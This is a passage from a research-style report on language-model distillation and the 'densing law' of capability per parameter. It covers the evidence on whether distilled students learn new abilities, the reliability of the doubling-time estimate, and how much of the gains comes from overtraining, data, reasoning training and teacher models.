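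R1, by contrast, scored higher on SimpleQA (30.1%) than DeepSeek-V3 (24.9%), an ordinary model with the same base, so learning to reason doesn't have to damage recall. But *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) warns that the models in such comparisons differ in their data, rewards and training methods all at once, so it is impossible to tell which of these caused the harm.

Tang and Yang ran a cleaner test with their artificial arithmetic. They taught a teacher five more random tables, which a student could not work out by reasoning. After on-policy distillation, students answered only 13% of questions about these tables correctly. The students almost never wrote the right answers, so on-policy distillation had few right answers to strengthen.

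Tang and Yang then switched to a loss that, like Hinton's original method, weights each possible token by the teacher's probability instead of the student's. Accuracy rose from 11% to 54% for one model and from 33% to 94% for another. A student can therefore learn facts from a teacher if the training covers them and penalizes the student for missing them, although its size limits how many it can store.

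Real facts hardly transferred with the usual on-policy loss. Tang and Yang trained a teacher on 809 questions about events of 2026, and it answered 84.6% of them correctly. The distillation used the same questions, but the student's score fell from 11.3% to 9.6%.

A student can pick up its teacher's confidence without the knowledge to justify it. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) gives an example from multiple-choice algebra. The teacher's average confidence was 74.5% and its accuracy 44.7%. A student trained on its probabilities was 48% confident and 26.6% accurate. Another student was trained on the probabilities of a small classifier that predicted the answer from the teacher's internal activations. Its confidence, 35.5%, was much closer to its accuracy, 29.4%.

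Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied self-distillation, in which one model is both teacher and student, and the teacher copy gets extra help, such as an expert's solution. The accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions rose from 31.0% to 49.1%. Its average stated confidence, already far too high at 90%, rose to 97%. The teacher could answer confidently because it had the solution, and the student learned to express the same confidence without it. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 59 points to 48, but only because accuracy rose more than confidence did.

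When Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence statements in the training text with the student's actual success rate on each question, the student's average confidence dropped to 38%, about 12 points below its accuracy. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) likewise reports that a student's confidence follows the labels in its training data, even on subjects the training did not cover. Developers seem able to correct overconfidence if they measure it.

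### New ability, or ability the base model already had?

Distilled reasoning models may succeed because the student learns something new from the teacher's traces, or because the traces bring out an ability that its base model already had, as Muennighoff and colleagues suggest for s1. In the second case, developers might be able to bring out the ability without a teacher.

Researchers often test this by allowing many attempts at each problem. If a model has probability p of solving a problem, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

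1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. So if distillation only makes the base model's rare solutions more common, the base model should catch up with the student as the number of attempts grows.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) shows R1's 7-billion-parameter student ahead of its base model at every number of attempts, and interprets this as a sign that the student learned new reasoning patterns from the teacher. Models trained with reinforcement learning and no teacher lost their lead over their base models as the number of attempts grew. Kim and colleagues found that R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student also stayed ahead of its base model on the 2025 AIME. With 256 attempts per problem, the student solved 70.0% of the problems at least once and the base model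 solved 56.7%, a difference of four problems on the 30-question exam. Doubling the base model's attempts did not raise its score.

Kim and colleagues think the student gained new knowledge and that new reasoning patterns alone would not have been enough. To test this, they trained another copy of the base model on a different teacher's solutions, using only problems that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but its advantage over the base model disappeared when both models had enough attempts. Of the 18 problems that the base model had solved only one to four times in 256, this student could no longer solve seven, and R1's student could no longer solve two.

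The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge, however. The second student was trained on at most 30,000 solutions, against 800,000 for R1's student, and all of them were for problems the base model could solve. More solutions, or harder problems, could explain the difference just as well.

Other results suggest that the student already had the ability. Training on the thousand traces used for s1 nearly doubled a model's AIME score, and a thousand examples are probably too few to teach much mathematics. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) also reports large gains from a small number of examples, and attributes them to two habits that the base model already had to some degree: trying several approaches and keeping track of its own progress. Tang and Yang cite a 2026 experiment by Ding and Zhang in which a model trained without a teacher to avoid its own low-probability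 tokens matched the reasoning gains from on-policy distillation.

Still, an ability that a base model has in some sense may be hard to bring out. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and it reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the distilled student of the same size scored 72.6%. A teacher may be the easiest source of good solutions, but not the only one. Kim and colleagues found that training a small model on its own correct solutions raised its score on new problems by only 0.8 points. Solutions from a copy that had been through reinforcement learning raised it by 11.6 points, although that copy had never had a teacher either. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also cites work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve.

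Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, looked for both effects in individual sentences. They collected answers from two of R1's students, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For each sentence, they compared the probabilities given by the teacher, the student and the original model the student was trained from. If the teacher's probability was much higher than the original model's, they attributed the sentence to the teacher. If the teacher and the original model gave similar probabilities but the student's was different, usually higher, they counted the sentence as a habit the original model already had and distillation strengthened.

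These two groups made up more than 70% of the sentences on average. Sentences from the teacher were more common in correct answers, and strengthened habits were more common in wrong ones. That is only a correlation, but when Liu and colleagues chose training examples with as many teacher sentences as possible, average scores were 1.7 to 2.5 points higher than with randomly chosen examples.

To separate the explanations, researchers need to test an ability that the base model could not have acquired earlier. Tang and Yang's random tables meet this condition, so the students that learned them did learn something new. The branching expressions may not meet it, because the base models had almost certainly seen nested brackets in their original training data.

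For mathematics, researchers could train a base model on text with one topic removed, then compare training on a teacher's traces on that topic with reinforcement learning and with training on an equal number of human solutions. They would have to check the reasoning as well as the answers, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a model given 256 attempts has a real chance of guessing the right one.

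Both explanations are probably right to some extent. Training on a thousand traces can bring out reasoning that a strong base model has mostly acquired already, while training on several hundred thousand also seems to give it new abilities. In either case, the copier needs a good base model, so the full cost of the copy includes what someone spent training that model.

### Students that beat their teachers

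Imitation alone does not train a student to surpass its teacher, so any extra ability has to come from somewhere else, such as checking the teacher's answers. If a teacher solves a type of problem 60% of the time and the developer discards its failures, the student sees only correct solutions. This may partly explain why phi-4 beat GPT-4o on GPQA. Checking works best in fields such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers.

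A student can also outperform its teacher when the teacher is given extra information. In the self-distillation experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the student scored 18 points higher than the model that taught it, because that model had expert solutions to work from during training.

A teacher's internal activations may also contain information that is missing from its answers. In the algebra experiment, the classifier that read them was right 50.3% of the time, compared with 44.7% for the teacher. The students were much too weak to use this extra information, and a developer needs the teacher's parameters to extract it.

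A student can also beat its teacher's single-attempt score by making more attempts. R1's 7-billion-parameter student scores 55.5% on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem, but 83.3% when it makes 64 attempts and gives its most common answer, compared with 79.8% for R1 with one attempt. If the answers are about equally long, the student's 64 attempts take roughly 12 times as much computing as R1's one, but far less memory. R1 also improves when it gives its most common answer, reaching 86.7%.

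## How fast is capability per parameter rising?

The main estimate, a doubling of the highest density about every 95 days, comes from *Densing Law of LLMs*, a 2024 preprint by researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. After a year at that rate, developers could match a given test score with about a fourteenth of the parameters. Other measurements also show small models improving quickly, but the rate depends heavily on the test.

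### How the densing law works

The hard part of measuring a model's density is estimating its effective size. The direct way would be to train a reference family at every size, up to hundreds of billions of parameters, and see which member matches the model's score. That would cost far too much, so the researchers trained small reference models and extrapolated:

1. They trained six reference models, with 5 million to about 830 million parameters, on the same body of text as MiniCPM-3-4B, one of the team's own small models.
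2. They fitted a curve that predicts a reference model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. The loss here measures how poorly the model predicts the correct answers to the test questions, along with reasoning steps that GPT-4o wrote for them.
3. They fitted a second curve that predicts a test score from the loss. Most of the small models only guessed at the answers, so for this step the researchers used stronger MiniCPM-3 models, with up to tens of billions of parameters.
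4. For each model they wanted to measure, they ran both curves backwards, from its score to a loss and from that loss to a size. This is the effective size.
5. They divided the effective size by the model's actual size.

The two curves are

loss = a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β)

score = d + c / (1 + exp(k × (loss − m)))

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their data. According to the first curve, the loss falls more and more slowly as a model grows. The second is S-shaped. It is flat near the guessing level, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. Because the loss also depends on the amount of text, the researchers set D to 1 trillion tokens whenever they calculated an effective size.

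As an example with invented constants, suppose that with 1 trillion tokens the fitted curves are loss = 0.2 + 0.6 × N^(−0.25), with N in billions, and score = 25% + 75% / (1 + exp(10 × (loss − 0.55))).

| Size of reference model | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.80 | 31% |
| 4 billion | 0.62 | 49% |
| 12 billion | 0.52 | 68% |
| 40 billion | 0.44 | 81% |

If a new model with 4 billion parameters scores 68%, its effective size is 12 billion and its density is 3. A reference model of the same actual size would score 49% and, by definition, have a density of 1.

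The researchers measured 29 open base models this way, starting with Meta's Llama-1 from February 2023. They tested knowledge with MMLU, logic with BBH, mathematics with MATH, and programming with HumanEval and MBPP. Llama-1 had a density below 0.1, so a reference model less than a tenth of its size would have matched it. Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, from 2024, had densities of about 3.

The researchers then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density so far:

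ln(highest density) = A × t + B

Here t is the number of days since Llama-1's release. A was estimated at about 0.0073, which gives a doubling time of ln 2 / 0.0073, or about 95 days. The preprint's headline figure of 3.3 months corresponds to rounding A to 0.007. For example, four months after Mistral-7B's release, MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched it with 35% of the parameters, while the formula predicts about 40%.

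Growth was slower before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. On MMLU alone, the preprint estimates the growth rate A at 0.0048 before ChatGPT and 0.0073 after, so the doubling time fell from about 144 days to 95. The researchers suggest that more investment and better small open models to build on sped up the growth.

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version of the preprint in November 2025. It covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. That is roughly elevenfold growth a year, compared with fourteenfold in the preprint. Because the list of models also changed, the difference is too small to show that growth had begun to slow.

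### Other measurements of small models

Puri's study of leaderboard models gives almost the same rate. The size needed for a fixed score fell tenfold over a year, which is equivalent to halving every 3.6 months. Puri averaged each model's scores on six tests, then found the 25th percentile of size among all models above a given average at a given date. This size fell at every level Puri examined, from 30% to 50%, and the trend was similar on each individual test.

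Puri's paper is from January 2026, but the improvement it describes is older. The leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, closed on March 13, 2025, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), so the year of improvement must have ended by then. Puri's result is also not fully independent of the densing law, since both studies cover open models from about the same period and include BBH and mathematics problems.

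Puri's curve also partly reflects which models were popular, because many entries on the leaderboard are variants of the same few base models. If hobbyists upload hundreds of variants of one good small model, the size a quarter of the way up the list falls, even though nobody has built a better small model.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues combined scores for about 5,000 models from Hugging Face's leaderboards with scores for 2,400 that they tested themselves, released up to March 2026. For each model size and date, they estimated the score that only about 2% of models exceed. For models with 13 billion parameters, this score rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems between the earliest and latest dates in the data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. By the latest date, the best small models had nearly caught up with the best large ones in mathematics, but large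 models still had a clear lead on MMLU-Pro.

The same researchers also measured the best scores for a given amount of training compute, and found much less change. They fitted a line that 98% of older models scored below, then checked what share of newer models also scored below it. On four of the six tests (BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, a test of reasoning about stories), the share stayed between 96% and 100%. The line moved up substantially only for mathematics. Even there, models released after the leaderboard closed improved mainly at the high end of training compute.

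If the best score per parameter rises while the best score per unit of training compute stays about the same, developers must be using more training compute per parameter. On those four tests, models came to need less compute to run for a given score, but not much less to train. The compute figures cover only the first phase of training and exclude any compute used on a teacher model.

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on one gaming graphics card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. The estimate combines four comparisons, which Longterm Wiki lists as 7 months on GPQA, 7 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 12 on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. In Epoch's GPQA data, the Korean model EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

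A steady lag means that small models are improving about as fast as the frontier. Part of the improvement comes from newer graphics cards, which can hold larger models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists its work on open models up to late October 2026, includes no newer estimate for consumer hardware. For open models of any size, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months in early 2026.

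### Falling prices

Smaller models are cheaper to run, so falling prices are sometimes cited as evidence of rising density. *Densing Law of LLMs* compares GPT-3.5, which cost $20 per million tokens in December 2022, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which performed better and cost $0.075 in August 2024, a 267-fold drop in 20 months. Puri gives a slower example from OpenAI, whose GPT-4.1, from April 2025, performs about as well as the GPT-4 of early 2023 on many tests at a fifteenth of the price. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that prices fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, with large differences between tasks.

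Prices continued to fall in 2026. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) compared OpenAI's budget model GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, the flagship model the company had released eleven weeks earlier, on 23 tests. Luna cost a fifth as much per token and scored higher on 9 tests, including 7 of the 10 that covered professional work and multi-step tasks. It scored lower on the other 14, and its score for recalling details from very long texts was about half the flagship's (41.3% against 81.5%). Whether Luna matched the flagship's performance at a fifth of the price per token therefore depends on what the buyer needs.

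These prices are closest to the running cost described in Section 1, and they can fall for reasons unrelated to model size. Providers can use better software and newer chips, process more requests at once, store parameters less precisely, or accept a lower profit. The densing-law researchers say that prices fell faster than density rose, and they credit better software and hardware for running the models.

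A falling price also doesn't show that training has become cheaper, because a company that has already paid for a large model can distill it and charge only enough to cover the cost of running the student model.

### How reliable is the doubling time?

In a 2026 blog post, *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, Benjamin and Lawrence call the densing law "very suspect". They object that its researchers calibrated it on tiny models of their own, did not control for obvious confounders and used "several statistical tricks" to make the result look more significant. The post is mainly about another paper and doesn't name the tricks, but the densing law preprint gives enough detail to check some of these objections.

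The researchers fitted the curve from size to loss using reference models with up to 0.83 billion parameters. Gemma-2-9B, with a density of about 3, has an effective size of about 27 billion, more than 30 times that of the largest reference model. They tested the second curve, from loss to score, by fitting it to models under 4 billion parameters and correctly predicting the scores of two much larger ones. This supports the second curve but doesn't test the extrapolation in the first.

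Small errors in that curve can greatly change the density estimate. In the invented example, α was 0.25. Suppose the true value were 0.22 and both versions of the curve agreed at 0.8 billion parameters, near the top of the range the researchers tested. The model with an estimated density of 3 would then have an effective size of about 17 billion parameters instead of 12 billion, and its density would be about 4.3. If α were 0.28, its density would be about 2.2.

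The doubling time changes too. For models of a fixed size, it is proportional to α, so an error that changed α from 0.25 to 0.22 would also change the doubling time from 95 days to 84. If the reference models instead needed half as many parameters for the same performance, all densities would halve and the doubling time would not change. The growth rate is therefore much more meaningful than the density of 3, but it still depends on the shape of the reference curve. The preprint states in a footnote that the growth rate depends on the reference models and the tests.

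#### Fitting only the record holders

The densing law fits a line to the best models at each date. This is a reasonable way to show what is possible, but records never fall, so they usually lie close to a rising line. The record also tends to rise through luck, including lucky test scores, as developers release more models. The preprint's R² of 0.91, which measures how well the line fits, is therefore weaker evidence for a steady law than it looks.

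Choosing the best models on a single test can give an even faster rate. In Epoch's data, s1, with about 33 billion parameters, scored 59.6% on GPQA in January 2025. Six months later, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B scored 61.1% with 4.2 billion. Between these two models, the size needed to score about 60% halved every two months. But this comparison uses only two models and one popular test, and both are reasoning models, while the densing law covers only base models.

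Measuring only base models can also make growth look too slow, because it leaves out most of what later training, including distillation on reasoning traces, adds to mathematical ability. Zhang, Jin and colleagues found that base models score close to the best fully trained models on MMLU-Pro but far below them on hard mathematics.

#### Tests that are too easy

Effective size becomes unreliable near a test's maximum score, where the score curve is flat. With the invented curves above, a rise from 50% to 52% increases the effective size by about an eighth, from 4.2 billion to 4.7 billion. A rise from 90% to 92% nearly doubles it, from 184 billion to 363 billion. Above about 98%, no reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens could match the score, whatever its size, so the formula gives no answer.

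Most of the small base models of 2023 and 2024 were well below this range, but the same tests would be a poor choice now. The best 13-billion-parameter models in the data of Zhang, Jin and colleagues score about 94% on hard MATH problems, and Kaliaperumal notes that o1 had passed the estimated level of human experts on MMLU by late 2024. The densing-law researchers recommend replacing the tests as models improve. But a new set of tests needs new reference curves, and densities from the old and new sets are not directly comparable.

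#### Contamination and tuning to tests

A model's score may also be too high because test questions were in its training text (contamination) or because its developer trained it on many similar problems. The densing-law researchers tested only base models partly to avoid this, since later training often includes problems like those in the tests. They concede that many developers now also add such material to the first phase of training, which inflates some models' scores. They left a correction to future work and planned to use newly written tests. Where possible, they also used scores that developers had published for their own models.

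If every model's density were inflated by the same factor, the doubling time would not change. The estimate would be too short only if developers tuned newer models more heavily than older ones. That is plausible, because the preprint links the problem to larger training sets and generated text, and developers have used more of both over time.

One way to detect tuning is to compare results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. *How far behind are open models?* did this with 17 tests and found open models 4 to 6 months behind the best proprietary models on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Tuning would explain the difference, although the private tests may also cover different abilities. Epoch likewise found the longest lag for small models on LMArena, which has no fixed list of questions to train on, though developers can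 still tune a model to write in a style that voters like.

Large models have the same problem. Kaliaperumal reports that in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, nearly four times the previous record. On Witness, a private puzzle test, the model was statistically tied with two others. Kaliaperumal thinks training on similar puzzles may explain the difference.

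Another test for contamination, by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, compared models released before and after the 2025 AIME questions appeared on February 6, 2025. Only the later models could have seen the questions. The researchers predicted each model's AIME score from its MATH-500 score and checked whether the later models beat their predictions by more than the earlier ones. The later models did slightly better on this measure, but with 90 models the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.15). The test covered only frontier models and one mathematics contest, so it offers little reassurance about small open models. It also can't detect general training on competition mathematics, which would raise both scores.

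#### Parameters or compute?

Benjamin and Lawrence also ask why the law uses parameters instead of training compute. Developers can raise a small model's density by training it on far more text, so the law would partly reflect how much they were willing to spend on training. Scores per unit of compute were stable on four of the tests used by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, which supports this objection.

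The densing-law researchers would probably agree with much of this objection. Their preprint attributes the rise largely to more and better training data, noting that Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. They present density as a guide for people running models on limited hardware, for whom the cost of training matters little. The objection is more serious for anyone who treats the doubling time as the rate at which training is becoming cheaper, which the law doesn't measure.

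Recall of obscure facts has not followed the densing law. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026 and found no significant gain in this recall per parameter. Benjamin and Lawrence found serious errors elsewhere in the paper but confirmed this result using models up to April 2026. They add that it doesn't refute the law, which was never meant to cover rare facts.

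### Density in 2026

The densing law's published data stop in April 2025. If the trend had continued until December 2026, the highest density would have risen about another 50-fold, and a base model with half a billion parameters would now match the densest 27-billion-parameter model of April 2025 on the same kinds of tests. Published evidence on newer models is based on other measures, so it does not establish whether this has happened.

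The technology research firm AIMultiple has an index of "intelligence density" covering 99 models up to October 2026. It divides test scores by the resources a model uses, including active parameters, training compute and price. With 2023 set at 100, the yearly figures are 155 for 2024, 715 for 2025 and 1,468 for 2026. This suggests that growth slowed from more than fourfold in 2025 to about twofold in 2026.

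The index is a weak guide, however. It divides a score by resources, and doubling that ratio is not the same as doubling effective size. Its yearly figures are also averages rather than records. The choice of tests greatly affects the result, and the index uses easier tests to calculate growth up to 2024 and harder ones after that. Between 2024 and 2025, density rose by 362% on the harder tests, because models had started close to zero, but by only 48% on the easier ones.

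Individual models show that very large gains are still possible in narrow fields. *VibeThinker-3B* (Zhang, 2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters that scored 94.3% on the 2026 AIME, matching or beating models orders of magnitude larger, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Judged by this contest alone, its capability density would be at least a hundred times that of some of them. But the developers selected and trained it for problems with checkable answers, and they argue that broad knowledge still requires many more parameters.

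The rate also depends heavily on which parameters are counted. Artificial Analysis tested Inkling-Small and Inkling 2 Mini, released four months apart, on a much broader set of tasks. Between the two releases, the total number of parameters needed for a given score halved about every five weeks, while the effective number of active parameters needed halved about every three and a half months.

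## What causes the rise, and how much of it is distillation?

A small model can match a larger one because its developer trained it for longer, used better data or a better design, taught it to reason, let it write more before answering, or distilled it from a teacher model. Most recent models combine several of these methods. Longer training was probably the largest cause of the rise among the base models of 2023 and 2024, which the densing law covers.

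### Overtraining

For any amount of training compute, there is a best balance between parameters and text. According to *Gemma 2*, 500 billion tokens is ten times the best amount for a model with 2 billion parameters, which implies a balance of about 25 tokens per parameter. Training a small model far beyond that point, called overtraining, uses training compute inefficiently, but it produces a better model of that size, and the developer saves money every time someone runs it.

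Meta trained Llama-3 on 15 trillion tokens of text, more than ten times as much as it used for Llama-1. For the 8-billion-parameter version, that is about 1,900 tokens per parameter, or 75 times the ratio that gives the best performance for a given amount of training compute.

The invented reference family from the previous section shows how much density overtraining can produce by itself. After 1 trillion tokens, its loss was 0.2 + 0.6 × N^(−0.25). Suppose that the 0.2 reflects the limited amount of text and shrinks as the text grows:

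loss = 0.6 × N^(−0.25) + 0.2 × D^(−0.25)

A model with 12 billion parameters has a loss of 0.52 after training on 1 trillion tokens. A model with 4 billion parameters reaches the same loss after about 17 trillion. The smaller model matches one three times its size, so its density is 3, with no teacher and no improvement in data or design. But training the smaller model takes nearly six times as much compute, 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP against 7.2 × 10^22. The returns also diminish, since doubling its training text to about 34 trillion tokens would raise the density only to about 3.7.

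Real models show the same trade-off. The table compares Llama-3 70B (2024) with two later models a fifth of its size. The compute figures use the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU.

| Model | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 79.2 | – |
| Qwen3 14B | 36 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | – | 83.7 |
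| Ministral 3 14B | at most 3 trillion | at most 2.5 × 10^23 | 79.4 | 82.0 |

Qwen3 14B has 80% fewer parameters than Llama-3 70B and probably scores slightly higher. Training it still took about half as much compute as training Llama-3 70B, because Alibaba used more than twice as much text.

The table leaves out the compute used to train the larger model behind Ministral 3 14B, from the French company Mistral, so Ministral seems to have needed only a twenty-fifth of Llama's compute. *Ministral 3* (2026) explains that Mistral made it by pruning Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters, and then used that model as the teacher. Training the larger model took another 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP for every trillion tokens.

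Estimates of how fast the compute needed for training is falling also suggest that overtraining matters. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, lists three estimates, in which the compute needed for a given performance halves every 6 to 8 months. Under the densing law, the number of parameters needed halves every 3.3 months. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so both can be true only if developers train on three to four times as much text each year to reach the same score.

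However, the compute estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold saving per year, with a likely range of 2 to 50 times, though this includes gains from later training. At the tenfold rate, the compute needed would halve every 3.6 months and the discrepancy would almost disappear.

### Better data and better designs

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained models with and without particular improvements to look for the source of that gain. Their models had at most 29 million parameters and used either the Transformer design, which nearly all language models now use, or the older LSTM design.

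Most of the changes, such as better ways to encode word positions or normalize a network's internal values, saved less than half the compute. Together with the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, they made training 7.9 times as efficient. Even with generous estimates for improvements that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, such as better data, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in larger training runs. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate it to 352-fold at a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A better rule for dividing compute between parameters and training text adds a factor of 3.7. Measured in doublings, these two changes make up 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues can explain. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 352-fold estimate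 extrapolates to more than 100,000 times the compute of those runs.

These results suggest that design changes explain little of the rise in density since 2023. Every model in the densing law is a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs had already happened, and Llama-1 already used several of the smaller improvements. But small language models can still take a lot of compute to train. The overtrained 4-billion-parameter model in the example above uses about 30 times that typical 2023 compute budget, so newer designs could help it in ways that tiny experiments would miss.

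Better training data seems to have contributed more than better training recipes. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of recipes and web text, using one open recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was equivalent to a twelvefold increase in compute, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase. Little of the gain from data can be distillation, because the newer collections are mostly better selections of web pages and Patel and Han did not test text generated for training.

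The gain is also small compared with the one the densing law describes. Recipes and data together improved efficiency by 57% a year. If developers had used all of that improvement to shrink their models, parameter counts would have fallen by about a third each year, while the densing law implies a fall of more than 90%. The tests were easy and the models tiny, so the real contribution of data may be larger.

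Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) defends a broader version of the claim, which counts text written by models as better data. Epoch AI considers this the strongest part of Millidge's case because learning from a larger model can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. But Epoch AI also notes that some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and generated text still found very fast progress.

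### The developer's "secret sauce"

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 non-reasoning models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to divide differences in MMLU-Pro scores among four factors: training compute, progress shared by all developers, each developer's own techniques, and each model's own peculiarities. For the highest-scoring models, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance.

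The result was different for small models. Mertens and colleagues looked for the least compute a major developer had used to reach a modest score of 15%, after correcting for guessing. This minimum fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 FLOP for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally to the drop.

Those techniques include using teacher models, and distillation may account for a good part of their contribution. Nvidia and Microsoft, the two most efficient developers in the regression, used their compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, while DeepSeek's advantage was only 2.3-fold. Microsoft's phi models learned from text written by OpenAI's models, and Nvidia made the Minitron models by pruning larger models and distilling them. Minitron's 10^21.4 FLOP would cover only about 100 billion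 tokens of training at its size, so the figure evidently omits the training of the larger model. Epoch AI warns that this kind of accounting makes distillation look like a pure gain in efficiency.

The regression can't separate the effect of teacher models from that of other things these companies did well. Microsoft, for example, also selected its human-written text carefully. Tuning models heavily to the tests would also make them look more efficient.

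Shared progress made training 7.5 times as efficient, but according to the regression coefficients, all of that gain came before mid-2024. Zhang, Jin and colleagues similarly found that the best MMLU-Pro score for a given amount of compute barely changed after that. Models continued to shrink after mid-2024, which again suggests that they were trained for longer or learned from teacher models whose compute nobody counted.

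### Reasoning and longer answers

Reasoning training cannot explain the densing law's doubling time, because the law covers only base models, but such training matters a great deal in newer comparisons. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes Google's smallest Gemma 4 model, E2B, as roughly matching Gemma 3 27B with a tenth of the parameters. E2B writes a reasoning trace before it answers, which Gemma 3 was not trained to do.

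| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 20.8 | 37.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.1 | 44.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 43.4 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 70.7 | 67.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 67.6 | 60.0 |

E2B scores much higher on tests where working through a problem helps most, but lower on the two that depend more on knowledge. Google's count of 2.3 billion parameters also excludes large lookup tables. With them, E2B has about 5 billion, so the reduction in size is about fivefold.

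Epoch AI lists an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much on tests such as GPQA and MATH as they would have from ten times more compute in the first phase of training. Some of that gain requires more computation when the models are used, because they write much longer answers. A density figure that counts only parameters leaves out this extra computation.

Reasoning also overlaps with the other causes. Millidge argues that reinforcement learning began to work partly because better data had produced base models that sometimes solved problems unaided, so there were successes to reward. Small models often learn to reason by training on a teacher's reasoning traces. In DeepSeek's experiments, this helped a 32-billion-parameter model far more than reinforcement learning alone. In competition mathematics, distillation may well be the largest single cause of the recent rise in density.

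### Are distilled models denser?

The strongest evidence against distillation as the main cause comes from *Densing Law of LLMs*, which compares five compressed models with the larger models they came from. Developers made Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B by pruning and distilling Llama-3.1-8B, and all three had a lower density than the original. Gemma-2-2B was also less dense than its teacher, Gemma-2-27B. Only Gemma-2-9B, which had the same teacher, was denser.

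The researchers had expected the opposite, at least for pruning, because pruning removes the parts of a network that matter least. They suggest that the compressed models had too little training afterwards. The Gemma models fit this explanation. Google trained the 27-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens, the 9-billion one on 8 trillion and the 2-billion one on 2 trillion.

A student can be less dense than its teacher and still be much denser than it would have been without one. *Gemma 2* reports a test of this. Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, once in the ordinary way and once with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The average score on three benchmarks was 60.3 without the teacher and 67.7 with it.

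Google also trained smaller models both ways and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Student's parameters | Without a teacher | With a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 23 | 21 |
| 400 million | 19 | 17 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 15 |

The 400-million-parameter model trained with a teacher predicted text as well as the 1-billion-parameter model trained without one. Distillation therefore increased the smaller model's effective size about 2.5-fold, roughly the gain that the densing law predicts over a little more than four months. Between Llama-1 and Gemma-2-9B, the highest density rose at least thirtyfold, or nearly five doublings. If distillation helped Gemma-2-9B by the same factor, it accounted for a little over one of those doublings. This is a rough estimate based on rounded figures for very small models.

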